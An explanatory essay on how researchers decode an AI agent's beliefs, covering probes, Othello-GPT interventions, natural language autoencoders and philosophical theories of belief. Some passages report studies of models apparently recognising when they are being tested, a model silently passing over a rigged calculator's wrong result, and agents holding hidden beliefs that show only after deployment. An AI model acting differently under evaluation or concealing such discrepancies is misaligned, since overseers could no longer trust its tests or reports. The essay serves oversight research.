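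An experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, shows how such checks work in a setting closer to an agent's. The model read about 4,000 simulated sessions on a website with a login page. Three failed logins locked the account permanently, logging out reset the count, and writing was allowed only after logging in. The account's state could be logged in, locked, in violation of the rules, or logged out with zero, one or two failures. This state never appeared in the transcripts, so the model could track it only by following the events.

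A linear probe identified the state 88.6% of the time. Always guessing the most common state would have scored 20%, and a classifier that received only the transcript scored 76.9%. This input-only baseline measures how much of the answer is easy to get from the text. The network computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain information about the account that the text lacks. A classifier that applied the login rules to the text would have been right every time. Beating a simple baseline therefore suggests that the network has partly interpreted the text.

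The best evidence for this came from transcripts in which the order of events mattered. For instance, logging into an account and then out leaves it in a different state from logging out and then in. The probe scored 80.8% on these transcripts, while a method that ignores order could have scored at most 60.4%. The researchers also trained probes on random labels that depended only on a transcript's phrasing. Probes on early layers could learn these labels too, so part of their high accuracy came from memorizing templates. The researchers therefore relied on the 18th layer, even though the fourth gave a higher score.

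When a probe gives a wrong answer, the network may represent something false, or it may represent nothing on the subject, in which case the probe's answer is only a guess. The login probe often confused accounts that had two failures with locked ones. In cases where only counting could separate them, it was right 50.8% of the time, and its wrong answers had 79–93% confidence. The researchers then trained two new probes on separate halves of the data. If the model had stored a wrong count, both probes should have found the same wrong answer, but they agreed on only 34% of the cases that the original probe had got wrong. The model had probably kept no count, so an observer who trusted the probe would have attributed to it a false belief that it didn't have. Agreement would have been less conclusive, because two probes can also learn the same misleading correlation from similar data.

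### The label problem

All of these checks assume that the labels match the agent's beliefs. Researchers usually label activations with the true state of the world, because they have a record of it. Those labels match what the agent believes only when the agent is right.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, and on 50 of them it is wrong about whether the square to its right is a wall. Scored against the true labels, a readout that always matches the agent's belief gets 95%, while one that always matches the truth gets 100%, even though it is wrong about the agent's belief on those 50 steps.

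| Readout | Score on truth labels, all 1,000 steps | Score on truth labels, the 50 steps | Share of all steps on which it matches the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the belief | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| Follows the truth | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Follows the truth, with 50 errors at random | 95% | about 95% | about 90.5% |

A researcher who sees only an overall score of 95% can't distinguish a perfect readout of the belief from a slightly noisy readout of the truth. The 950 steps where the agent was right don't help, because belief and truth have the same label on those steps.

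An agent's activations could contain a truth that the agent doesn't believe. A network that receives the whole board as text may carry that information into its later layers, where a probe can find it, even if the network uses something else to choose its move. Okcu and colleagues' agent may be an example, since it could correctly answer that its chosen direction was blocked. The problem is smaller when the agent can't see the wall, because its activations can't record information it never received.

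Training the probe makes the problem worse. If the activations contain both a record of the truth and a different record that guides the agent's moves, the loss is lower for a probe that reads the first, because the truth fits all 1,000 labels. More data of the same kind would only make the probe better at reading the truth instead of the record that guides the agent's moves.

When a model reads about someone else's beliefs, researchers can label what that person believes separately from what is true. In one story from Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, either with or without Noor seeing. The statement "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" is false in both versions, but Noor believes it if she missed the swap. The researchers trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the components that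 move information between tokens. Probes on many heads accurately predicted whether such statements were true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting what the character believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

A language model can therefore encode a false belief separately from the facts, at least when the belief belongs to a character. Zhu and colleagues also interpret the probes for the truth as showing the model's own belief. Their experiment can't establish that, because the model read the whole story and had no false belief that would have distinguished its own belief from the truth.

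### Labels for what the agent believes

One remedy is to misinform the agent on purpose, for example by giving it a map with a wall in the wrong place, and then check whether the probe's output matches the map or the real board. This works even for a probe trained on true labels from ordinary boards, because only the test requires false maps. The researcher can also create as many informative steps as necessary, instead of waiting for the agent to make 50 mistakes.

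However, an agent may not believe what it is told. A probe whose answer matches the false map may have recovered the agent's belief or only a record of what the map showed. The researcher also needs evidence from behavior, such as the agent walking around a wall that isn't there.

Researchers can also take the labels from behavior. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for doing this with animals, called inverse rational control. It is a form of inverse planning that looks for the reward function and the understanding of the task, which may be mistaken, that make the animal's actions most likely. Xaq Pitkow, one of the researchers, explained in an interview (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021, *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*) that they give the animal's task to a family of artificial agents, each of which behaves optimally for a different world,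 and find the one whose behavior best matches the animal's. They can then calculate what that agent would believe at every moment and look for those beliefs in the animal's neural activity.

The demonstration used an artificial neural network rather than an animal, so both the behavior and the neural activity were simulated. According to an abstract by Pitkow, the group trained the network on a foraging task, inferred its beliefs from its behavior, and recovered the properties of its activity that implemented those beliefs. Using an artificial network makes the work more relevant to AI agents, but a network trained on one foraging task is much easier to study than a language model.

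*Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* applied a related idea to measured brain activity. The mice's expectations, which biased their decisions, were based on their previous actions rather than previous stimuli. The researchers found this "subjective prior" throughout the brain, from early sensory areas to motor areas. They acknowledge that the signal in motor areas could also be called motor preparation.

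That ambiguity affects any probe trained on labels taken from behavior. In the example with two closed rooms, an agent that always wants coffee goes left whenever it believes the coffee is on the left. A probe trained on those trials could learn to detect the plan to go left instead of the belief. Adding trials in which the agent wants tea would separate the belief from the plan, because the agent would then go right while holding the same belief.

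Any mistake about what the agent wants also carries over into belief labels inferred from its behavior. As with ToMnet, a probe's agreement with the kind of labels it was trained on is weak evidence that it decodes the agent's beliefs. A better test is whether the probe predicts what the agent will do in situations that weren't used to produce the labels.

### Changing the activations

Even with perfect labels, a probe shows only that information can be decoded from a model's activations. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers intervene on the activations during a run. Steering adds a vector to the activations, while patching replaces them with others, often from a different run.

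The classic example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on 20 million random games of Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change color. Each game in the training data was a list of squares in the order of play, and the network learned to predict legal next moves without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorized games.

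Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers picked a square and adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a different color for it. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

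These results also help with the label problem. The probes had learned from true boards, but the intervention gave the network a false internal board, and the network's predictions followed that board rather than the moves in its input.

The linear probes' poor results depended on what the researchers had trained them to detect. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to tell whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as high as 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports that linear probes succeeded with this description of the board.

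The network predicts moves for both players, so a direction that means "mine" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe for black would have to reverse its weights every turn, but they are fixed. A nonlinear probe can recover the color by combining "mine" with whose turn it is. Using "mine" instead of black also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding one vector at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

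A probe may therefore fail because the researchers chose different variables from the ones the network uses to represent the world. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that the representations networks learn often don't match the natural variables of a subject. An agent in a grid world might clearly represent "there is a wall to my right" even if a probe for "there is a wall in row 3, column 5" does badly.

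A representation can affect a decision without being its only basis. Late in the game, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves before the layer where the full board could be decoded. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Changing the internal board still changed the network's predictions in these positions.

A probe can sometimes decode a belief even though its direction is no use for steering. When Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral's activations in the direction that a probe associated with the character's belief, the model's accuracy on questions about false beliefs went from 33% to 30%. Using a direction for false statements that the character believes raised accuracy to 66%. A random direction left it at 33%, so the improvement wasn't just an effect of disturbing the network. But the direction that raised accuracy on false beliefs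 also lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%, so it may have made the model more inclined to treat characters as mistaken, in addition to helping it track what they had seen.

### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers can use probes to test only for things they have already thought of. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes activations in ordinary text, which may reveal something they weren't looking for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents NLAs developed at Anthropic for several Claude models.

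An NLA consists of two language models, both based on the model under study. The verbalizer receives a prompt asking it to describe a list of activations, with the activations inserted in place of one of the prompt's tokens, and writes a few short passages. The reconstructor receives only those passages and has to reproduce the activations. The two are trained together to minimize

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

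where h is the original list of activations, z is the verbalizer's description, and AR(z) is the reconstruction. Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the average of the activations. A reconstructor that always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for Claude scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Training can't start from unmodified copies of the model, because a verbalizer that has never received activations in place of a word writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer first learned to write these guesses when given the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activations from the guesses. The main phase of training rewards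 the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. It also penalizes the verbalizer for straying from its initial style, because a description can allow good reconstruction without being readable English.

The researchers edited the descriptions to test whether they were connected to behavior. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words to match. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

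Another test came closer to changing a belief. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This made it give odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did. They took this as evidence that the description had captured a belief about the reward.

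Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the edit may have worked like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalized. If so, the result shows that the activations influence the choice of number, but not whether they encode a belief or something else, such as a record of the instructions. The choice of an even number also depended on small details of the prompt.

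Anthropic has used NLAs to detect when a model suspects that it is being tested. Nobody can observe this suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed in situations that should raise or lower it. They compared tests with real use, steered the model toward or away from the idea of being tested, and made test prompts more realistic. The share of transcripts in which the descriptions indicated awareness of a test generally moved in the expected direction, even when the model wrote almost nothing about being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this awareness on 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

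Šekrst and Geld object that activations encoding that a prompt is artificial or has the format of a benchmark would respond to the same three changes. The descriptions seem to track some difference between tests and real use, but the model might register that difference without concluding that it is in a test. The percentages also don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test, because the researchers counted a transcript if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens indicated awareness of a test.

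### Why descriptions can be wrong

NLAs often confabulate, producing fluent claims with no basis in the activations or the text. For instance, the description of the rabbit couplet included the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which wasn't in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* puts the accuracy of the Opus 4.6 NLA at 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for claims about particular people or things, and 24% for claims about details.

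Training doesn't prevent this, because it rewards descriptions that the reconstructor can use, whether or not they are true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that researchers still treat reconstruction quality as a test of faithfulness. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that this test can be misleading. The researchers trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, except that they had Claude make false initial guesses. This NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, with an FVE of 0.68 instead of 0.70, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even for the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main phase of training.

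False descriptions can support good reconstructions if they contain a few useful facts. Most of the false descriptions correctly quoted the last word of the text, and an NLA trained to describe only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. The descriptions may also be false in consistent ways. If the verbalizer described every recipe as a text about dogs, the reconstructor could learn that "dogs" stands for a recipe. The experiment used a small model and limited training data, so the NLAs for Claude may be much better. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more accurate claims than the one for Qwen, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61, which is another reason not to treat reconstruction as a measure of truth.

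The most worrying result for decoding a particular belief comes from *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), which tested whether an NLA's reconstructor could pick out the correct account of some activations. The reconstructor picked the correct account over accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from the correct account by one false claim, it picked the correct one only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. An observer who wants to know whether an agent believed a square was open or blocked would face this second kind of choice, because the two accounts would differ in a single claim.

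In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made NLAs' claims about the text substantially more accurate by adding a short final phase of training, in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalized those it could show to be false. When they used these rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The method can't check claims about what the model being studied believes, so it could make an NLA more reliable about the text without making it more reliable about beliefs.

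Bazzani and Mossing also compared NLAs with an input-only baseline. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's writer or the period of a book. Qwen usually did better with an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations than with the text itself, so the descriptions contained information that the model had encoded but couldn't readily report. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better than Qwen from the text alone. NLAs were less successful at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes to the method helped much. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what a model would have done under other circumstances.

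Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to suggest explanations and other methods to test them. They give more weight to general themes and to claims that recur across neighboring tokens. They also have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine, because the verbalizer generates roughly 500 tokens for every token it describes.

In one case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and the researchers confirmed this by tracing which internal features contributed to the output. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy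 at that point and had not planned to deceive the user.

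## Which states count as beliefs when the two methods disagree

Suppose an agent keeps walking into the wall to its right. An observer concludes that it believes the square there is open, but a carefully tested probe puts the probability of a wall at 0.95. One of these results may be a mistake that more data would expose. But two people with all the data could still disagree about what the agent believes, because they could disagree about what a belief is.

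### Belief as a pattern in behavior

For interpretationists, an agent believes something if attributing that belief to it is part of the best way to make sense of its behavior. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes an observer who treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. He calls this strategy the intentional stance and claims that any system whose behavior it predicts reliably and extensively is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes a more cautious early version of his view, in which treating a computer this way was a practical decision that left open whether it really had beliefs.

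The best argument for this view is that people have always learned one another's beliefs from behavior alone. The obvious objection is that it makes beliefs depend on the observer. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers with a picture of black and white bars made of 900 dots, with random errors. He argues that the bars are really there because "alternating bars, with these exceptions" is a shorter description than a list of every dot.

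The same test works for an agent's moves. Listing 1,000 moves, each in one of four directions, takes 2,000 bits. Suppose someone who has the boards can predict 950 of them by assuming that the agent knows where the walls are and wants to reach the goal. Listing the 50 exceptions takes only about 360 bits, plus the length of the assumption, and this saving exists whether or not anyone notices it.

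*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies this idea in an experiment. The researchers asked language models many questions about the same case, such as a patient who might have chronic kidney disease. They tested whether a single number for how strongly the model believed something about the case could reproduce all its answers. Highly capable models were coherent enough for the number to predict their behavior. For an interpretationist, that is good evidence of belief, but the paper leaves open whether belief also requires a particular internal state.

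Dispositionalists such as Eric Schwitzgebel also define belief without reference to internals. On their view, believing that a square is blocked means being disposed to walk around it, say that it is blocked, plan routes that avoid it, and so on. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes Schwitzgebel's behavioral condition for a language model to believe P, which is that the model consistently outputs P, or text with similar content, when asked directly.

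An agent can have some of these dispositions and lack others, which Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing. The GPT-OSS-20B agent that Okcu and colleagues studied may be an example, since it correctly answered that its way was blocked but walked into the wall anyway. A dispositionalist would say there is no further fact about what it really believed.

On either view, a probe result can't overrule behavior. If a probe decodes "wall" in an agent that acts as if the square were open, this shows at most that the observer has sampled too little behavior. The decoded state is a belief only if the agent would walk around the wall in some other circumstances.

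### Belief as an internal state

Representationalists think of behavior as a symptom of belief, as fever is a symptom of infection. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes beliefs, on this view, as internal states that carry information, have content that can be true or false, can cause things to happen, and play a certain role in the system. Jerry Fodor held that in people these states are formulas in a "language of thought", and philosophers including Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defend a similar view today.

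This view fits the ordinary idea that people can have beliefs they never reveal. It also gives an answer where behavior doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an agent that skillfully pursues a goal can behave exactly like one that tries to avoid the goal and always fails. A representationalist can say that only one description is true of a given agent, because different internal states would be producing the same behavior. An interpretationist has to find another reason to prefer one description, or accept that neither is more correct.

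Representationalists have difficulty saying which role makes an internal state a belief. The usual answer, from Hume and Davidson, is that beliefs combine with desires to produce actions. On this account, a representationalist needs evidence about how a state affects actions as well as about what it encodes.

### Three test cases

An agent could move perfectly around a 7-by-7 board by looking up each position in a table of correct moves. The table would need about 330 quadrillion entries, because there are 2,352 ways to place the agent and the goal, and each of the other 47 squares can be open or blocked. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar imaginary machine, which held conversations by looking up stored replies, to argue that intelligent behavior doesn't guarantee intelligence.

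An interpretationist seems committed to saying that this agent has beliefs, because "it knows where the walls are and wants to reach the goal" describes its behavior far more briefly than the table does. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, which allows talk of beliefs only when it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. The rule is meant to exclude thermostats, because temperature already explains their behavior simply. The agent passes this test too, because the entries in its table have nothing in common except that they suit an agent with those beliefs and that goal.

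A representationalist would deny that the agent has beliefs, and this seems the better answer. No part of the machine stands for a particular wall on every board where that wall appears. Changing what the agent "believes" about one square would require rewriting a vast number of separate entries, and a probe fitted to some entries would not generalize to the rest.

The case matters less in practice, because nobody could build such a table for a complicated environment. An agent that succeeds in situations unlike any it was trained on must be doing something other than looking up its actions in a table. Othello-GPT still predicted legal moves after Li and colleagues had removed a quarter of the possible games from its training data, which is evidence that it was not relying on such a table.

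An agent could have an accurate map in its network but never use it. Suppose it finds its way by keeping a wall on its left, and walks past shortcuts marked on the map. A probe could read the map perfectly. Interpretationists would say the agent doesn't believe what the map shows, since nothing it does depends on the map. Representationalists would agree, because the map plays no role in producing action. Only someone who counts any accurate internal record as a belief would get this case wrong, and investigators do this when they read beliefs straight off a probe.

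Language models may contain something like this map. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that used activations from the 12th layer of Llama-3-8B to distinguish true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. In later layers, the information either disappeared or took a form that a linear classifier couldn't separate well. A model's middle layers can therefore encode that a statement is false even when the model goes on to endorse it. Later layers may still use the information in a form that the classifier misses.

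It is harder to say what an agent believes if it consults the map to answer questions but not to choose moves. Dispositionalists would call this in-between believing. Some other philosophers hold that beliefs can be fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different beliefs. Friedman and Duede point out that an investigator could discover such fragments only by observing the agent in many contexts.

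The last case is an actor who never leaves the role of a man who believes the Earth is flat. A representationalist would say that the actor believes the Earth is round, and that this belief helps explain his performance, because he uses it to work out what a flat-earther would get wrong. An interpretationist's answer would depend on what "never" means. If the actor would drop the role to escape a fire or win a large enough bet, his dispositions differ from a real flat-earther's, and the observer has not seen a situation that reveals the difference. If he would stay in the role in every possible situation, including alone and at the cost of his life, an interpretationist would say that he has become a flat-earther.

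For an AI agent, the first kind of actor is more worrying. Both sides agree that it has a hidden belief, but testers may be unable to stage the situation that would reveal it, such as having real control over a company's servers. Internal evidence is most valuable when testers can't collect the behavior they need, but it requires careful interpretation. Zhu and colleagues found that a language model can encode a character's beliefs separately from the facts, so a probe might detect the role's beliefs instead of the actor's.

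Agents can also act on a claim that they neither believe nor pretend to believe. Philosophers call this acceptance. For example, a lawyer may build a case on a client's story while having no view about whether it is true. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes can't distinguish acceptance from belief, because accepted claims also influence behavior and have to fit with other claims. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. The lawyer might rely on the client's story in court but refuse to lend the client money based on it.

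### Four criteria for a decoded belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the network but count a state as a belief only if it also guides behavior. They start with internals partly because the usual ways to elicit beliefs from people don't work on language models. An economist can learn which of P and Q someone thinks is more likely by offering them a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein also describe the behavior of language models as very limited. This was a fair description of chatbots, but it fits agents less well because they act over many steps and can face real consequences within a task.

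Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it satisfies four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the truth, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. They compare this to Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which holds that an interpreter can make sense of people only by assuming that their beliefs are mostly true. The criterion still allows for some false beliefs.

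Accuracy alone is not enough, because a probe may track something that only correlates with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann showed this in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. Other researchers had trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and the probes had done well on subjects left out of their training. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30b, then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six results were worse than chance. Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the training data included some negated statements.

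Adding more negations might fix this particular problem, but the argument is more general. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and those that are true also tend to be widely believed, easy to verify online and stated in textbooks. A probe that detected whether most people believe a statement would score as well on such a dataset as one that detected truth. But it would fail on questions where the truth is unknown or common opinion is wrong, which are the ones people would most like to use a probe for.

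Coherence means that decoded beliefs should be consistent with one another. A representation that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should mark a statement and its paraphrase the same way. It should also handle combined statements consistently, for example by marking two statements joined by "and" as true only when it marks both as true. Researchers can check this without knowing which statements are true.

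However, many things other than belief are coherent. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* tested a method called contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe p on pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, without any labels. The probe minimizes the average over all pairs of

[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term of the loss penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. On LLaMA 30b the probes achieved a low loss but were only 50–57% accurate, so they sorted statements in a coherent way that had almost nothing to do with truth. The method also can't measure how confident a model is. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 add 0.16 to the loss, while 0.99 and 0.01 add only 0.0001, so training pushes the probe toward certainty regardless of how confident the model is.

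No one should expect perfect coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact probabilistic coherence in the representations it examines, and argues for treating coherence as a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein also treat it as a matter of degree, because people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

Uniformity means that one decoding method should work across subjects. If a probe works for cities and arithmetic, investigators have more reason to trust it on a subject where nobody knows the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this criterion is partly practical. A model could track truth differently in each subject, but that would be of little use to an investigator.

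Friedman and Duede review research suggesting that language models represent truth in an only partly uniform way, along two directions. One generalizes to new subjects, while the other depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot tell the two apart, which could explain why some probes did worse than chance on negations.

Use means that the model should rely on the representation as an agent relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model choosing what to take outside in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, it should stop recommending the umbrella and perhaps suggest a newspaper. This resembles the interventions on Othello-GPT, but the correct result is harder to specify. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs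 but would act on them differently. Testing for use therefore requires some idea of the model's goal, and inferring beliefs from behavior has the same problem.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four criteria on language models that generate text one token at a time. They applied linear probes, with controls, to the models' main stream of activations and to individual attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed later behavior. Coherence was moderate. Probes generalized across subjects when their training data was diverse. Results were most encouraging for individual attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism.

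This is good evidence that language models have internal states that do much of what beliefs do. It is less helpful when a probe and an agent's behavior disagree. The use criterion matters most in those cases, because the unread map could satisfy accuracy, coherence and uniformity and would fail only on use. The actor's private view of the Earth would satisfy all four criteria, but so would many claims that an agent accepts without believing.

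### Thought logging and the need for behavior

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets researchers the more ambitious goal of identifying an AI system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the system's attitude toward the proposition, because believing that a war has started is very different from wanting one to start.

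Chalmers proposes a "thought log" that would record all of a system's most important attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, then the judgment that moving the queen to a certain square will win, with 0.8 confidence, and then the goal of making that move. An investigator with such a log for the agent at the wall could see whether it believed the square was open or had some other goal.

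The proposal builds on a 1974 paper by the philosopher David Lewis, who asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man named Karl could work out what Karl believed and wanted. In Davidson's version, the interpreter knew only Karl's behavior. Chalmers points out that Lewis's version, which Lewis considered an imaginary exercise, is closer to a practical task for AI, because researchers can record everything a network computes and rerun it under different conditions.

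They lack a theory that leads from those facts to attitudes. Most existing theories rely on two principles. One is information, where a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. The other is use, where a state represents whatever would make sense of its effects. Probes rely mostly on information and interventions mostly on use. Chalmers notes that information works well for perception but badly for abstract ideas such as democracy, and that use often leaves several interpretations open, so theories increasingly combine the two.

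Current methods are far from producing a thought log. A standard probe tests one proposition at a time, needs labels, and doesn't obviously extend from beliefs to goals. Natural language autoencoders are more open-ended, but they tend to confabulate, which makes them unreliable as a log. Interventions can also change something narrower than a belief. In one experiment Chalmers describes, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

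Friedman and Duede reply that a search inside the network can't succeed without much more attention to behavior. They draw on a critique of neuroscience that makes the same point with weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through an electric field. Researchers mapped in detail how the fish's brains respond to signals spread across the whole body. Others discovered only by watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, and that prey produce narrow, local ones. Tests with local signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had missed.

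For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompt, the available tools, the earlier conversation, and the model's training or standing instructions to rule out other explanations of an internal state, such as acceptance. They would have researchers keep using probes, and Chalmers gives behavior a role too, since he thinks a tendency to act on one's beliefs and desires is probably part of having them. Friedman and Duede differ from Chalmers mainly over where to start. They think many questions about trust and safety can be answered by studying behavior without settling whether a model has beliefs at all. That seems too optimistic for an agent that behaves differently when it detects a test, a possibility they acknowledge.

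### What to do about a mismatch

An interpretationist would recommend more varied behavioral tests for the agent that keeps walking into the wall. Investigators could raise the penalty for collisions, move the goal, or reward the agent for choosing a different direction. If the agent starts to avoid the wall when the penalty rises, it probably knew about the wall all along, and the observer was wrong about its goal. If it acts in every situation as if the square were open, an interpretationist would conclude that it believes the square is open and that the probe detects something else.

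A dispositionalist would run the same tests but might refuse to summarize the results as a single belief. The most accurate description available could be that the agent says the square is blocked when asked but walks into it when moving. A developer could use this description to decide which of the agent's outputs to rely on.

A representationalist would test whether the state that the probe found affects the agent's moves. If changing the decoded "wall" to "open" has no effect, the agent may not be using that state, and the next step is to look for what does control its moves. If the change makes the agent more likely to go right, the agent was already using information about the wall, and something else must explain why it walked into the wall. Herrmann and Levinstein would add tests on rephrased and unfamiliar boards to check that the probe detects the wall and not some feature of the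 text that usually accompanies a wall.

These investigations would usually lead to the same answer. An exception is an agent whose decoded belief passes every internal test but never changes its behavior in any situation investigators can devise. A representationalist would report a hidden belief, while an interpretationist would say there is no evidence of one. Someone deciding whether to deploy the agent should take the representationalist's report seriously, because the belief may affect behavior only in a situation that arises after deployment.

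## Both methods applied to one agent in a grid world

Two studies with four authors in common compare GPT-OSS-20B's moves on grid boards with beliefs decoded from its activations. Arghal and colleagues decoded a map of each board and checked whether the agent's wrong moves would have been right on that map. Okcu and colleagues also estimated how much the agent valued each position, to measure how far its moves fell short of the best moves given its decoded beliefs. Both studies found mismatches, but it is hard to tell how many are the agent's failures and how many are measurement errors.

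### A map decoded from activations

Arghal and colleagues generated 300 boards of different sizes and wall densities, and counted a move as right if it lay on a shortest route to the goal. The agent got 97.3% of its moves right on 7-by-7 boards and 78.7% on 15-by-15 boards. It made no mistakes on boards without obstacles, but got about a third of its moves wrong on the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a board, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. An agent trying to reach the goal would behave like this if it found some boards difficult, so it was reasonable to interpret this agent's mistakes on the assumption that it was trying to get there.

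The researchers recorded activations at the last three tokens before the model began to reason, mainly at layer 15. A probe took these activations and one square's coordinates, and predicted whether the square was a wall, an open space, the agent's position or the goal. Running the probe on every square produced a full map.

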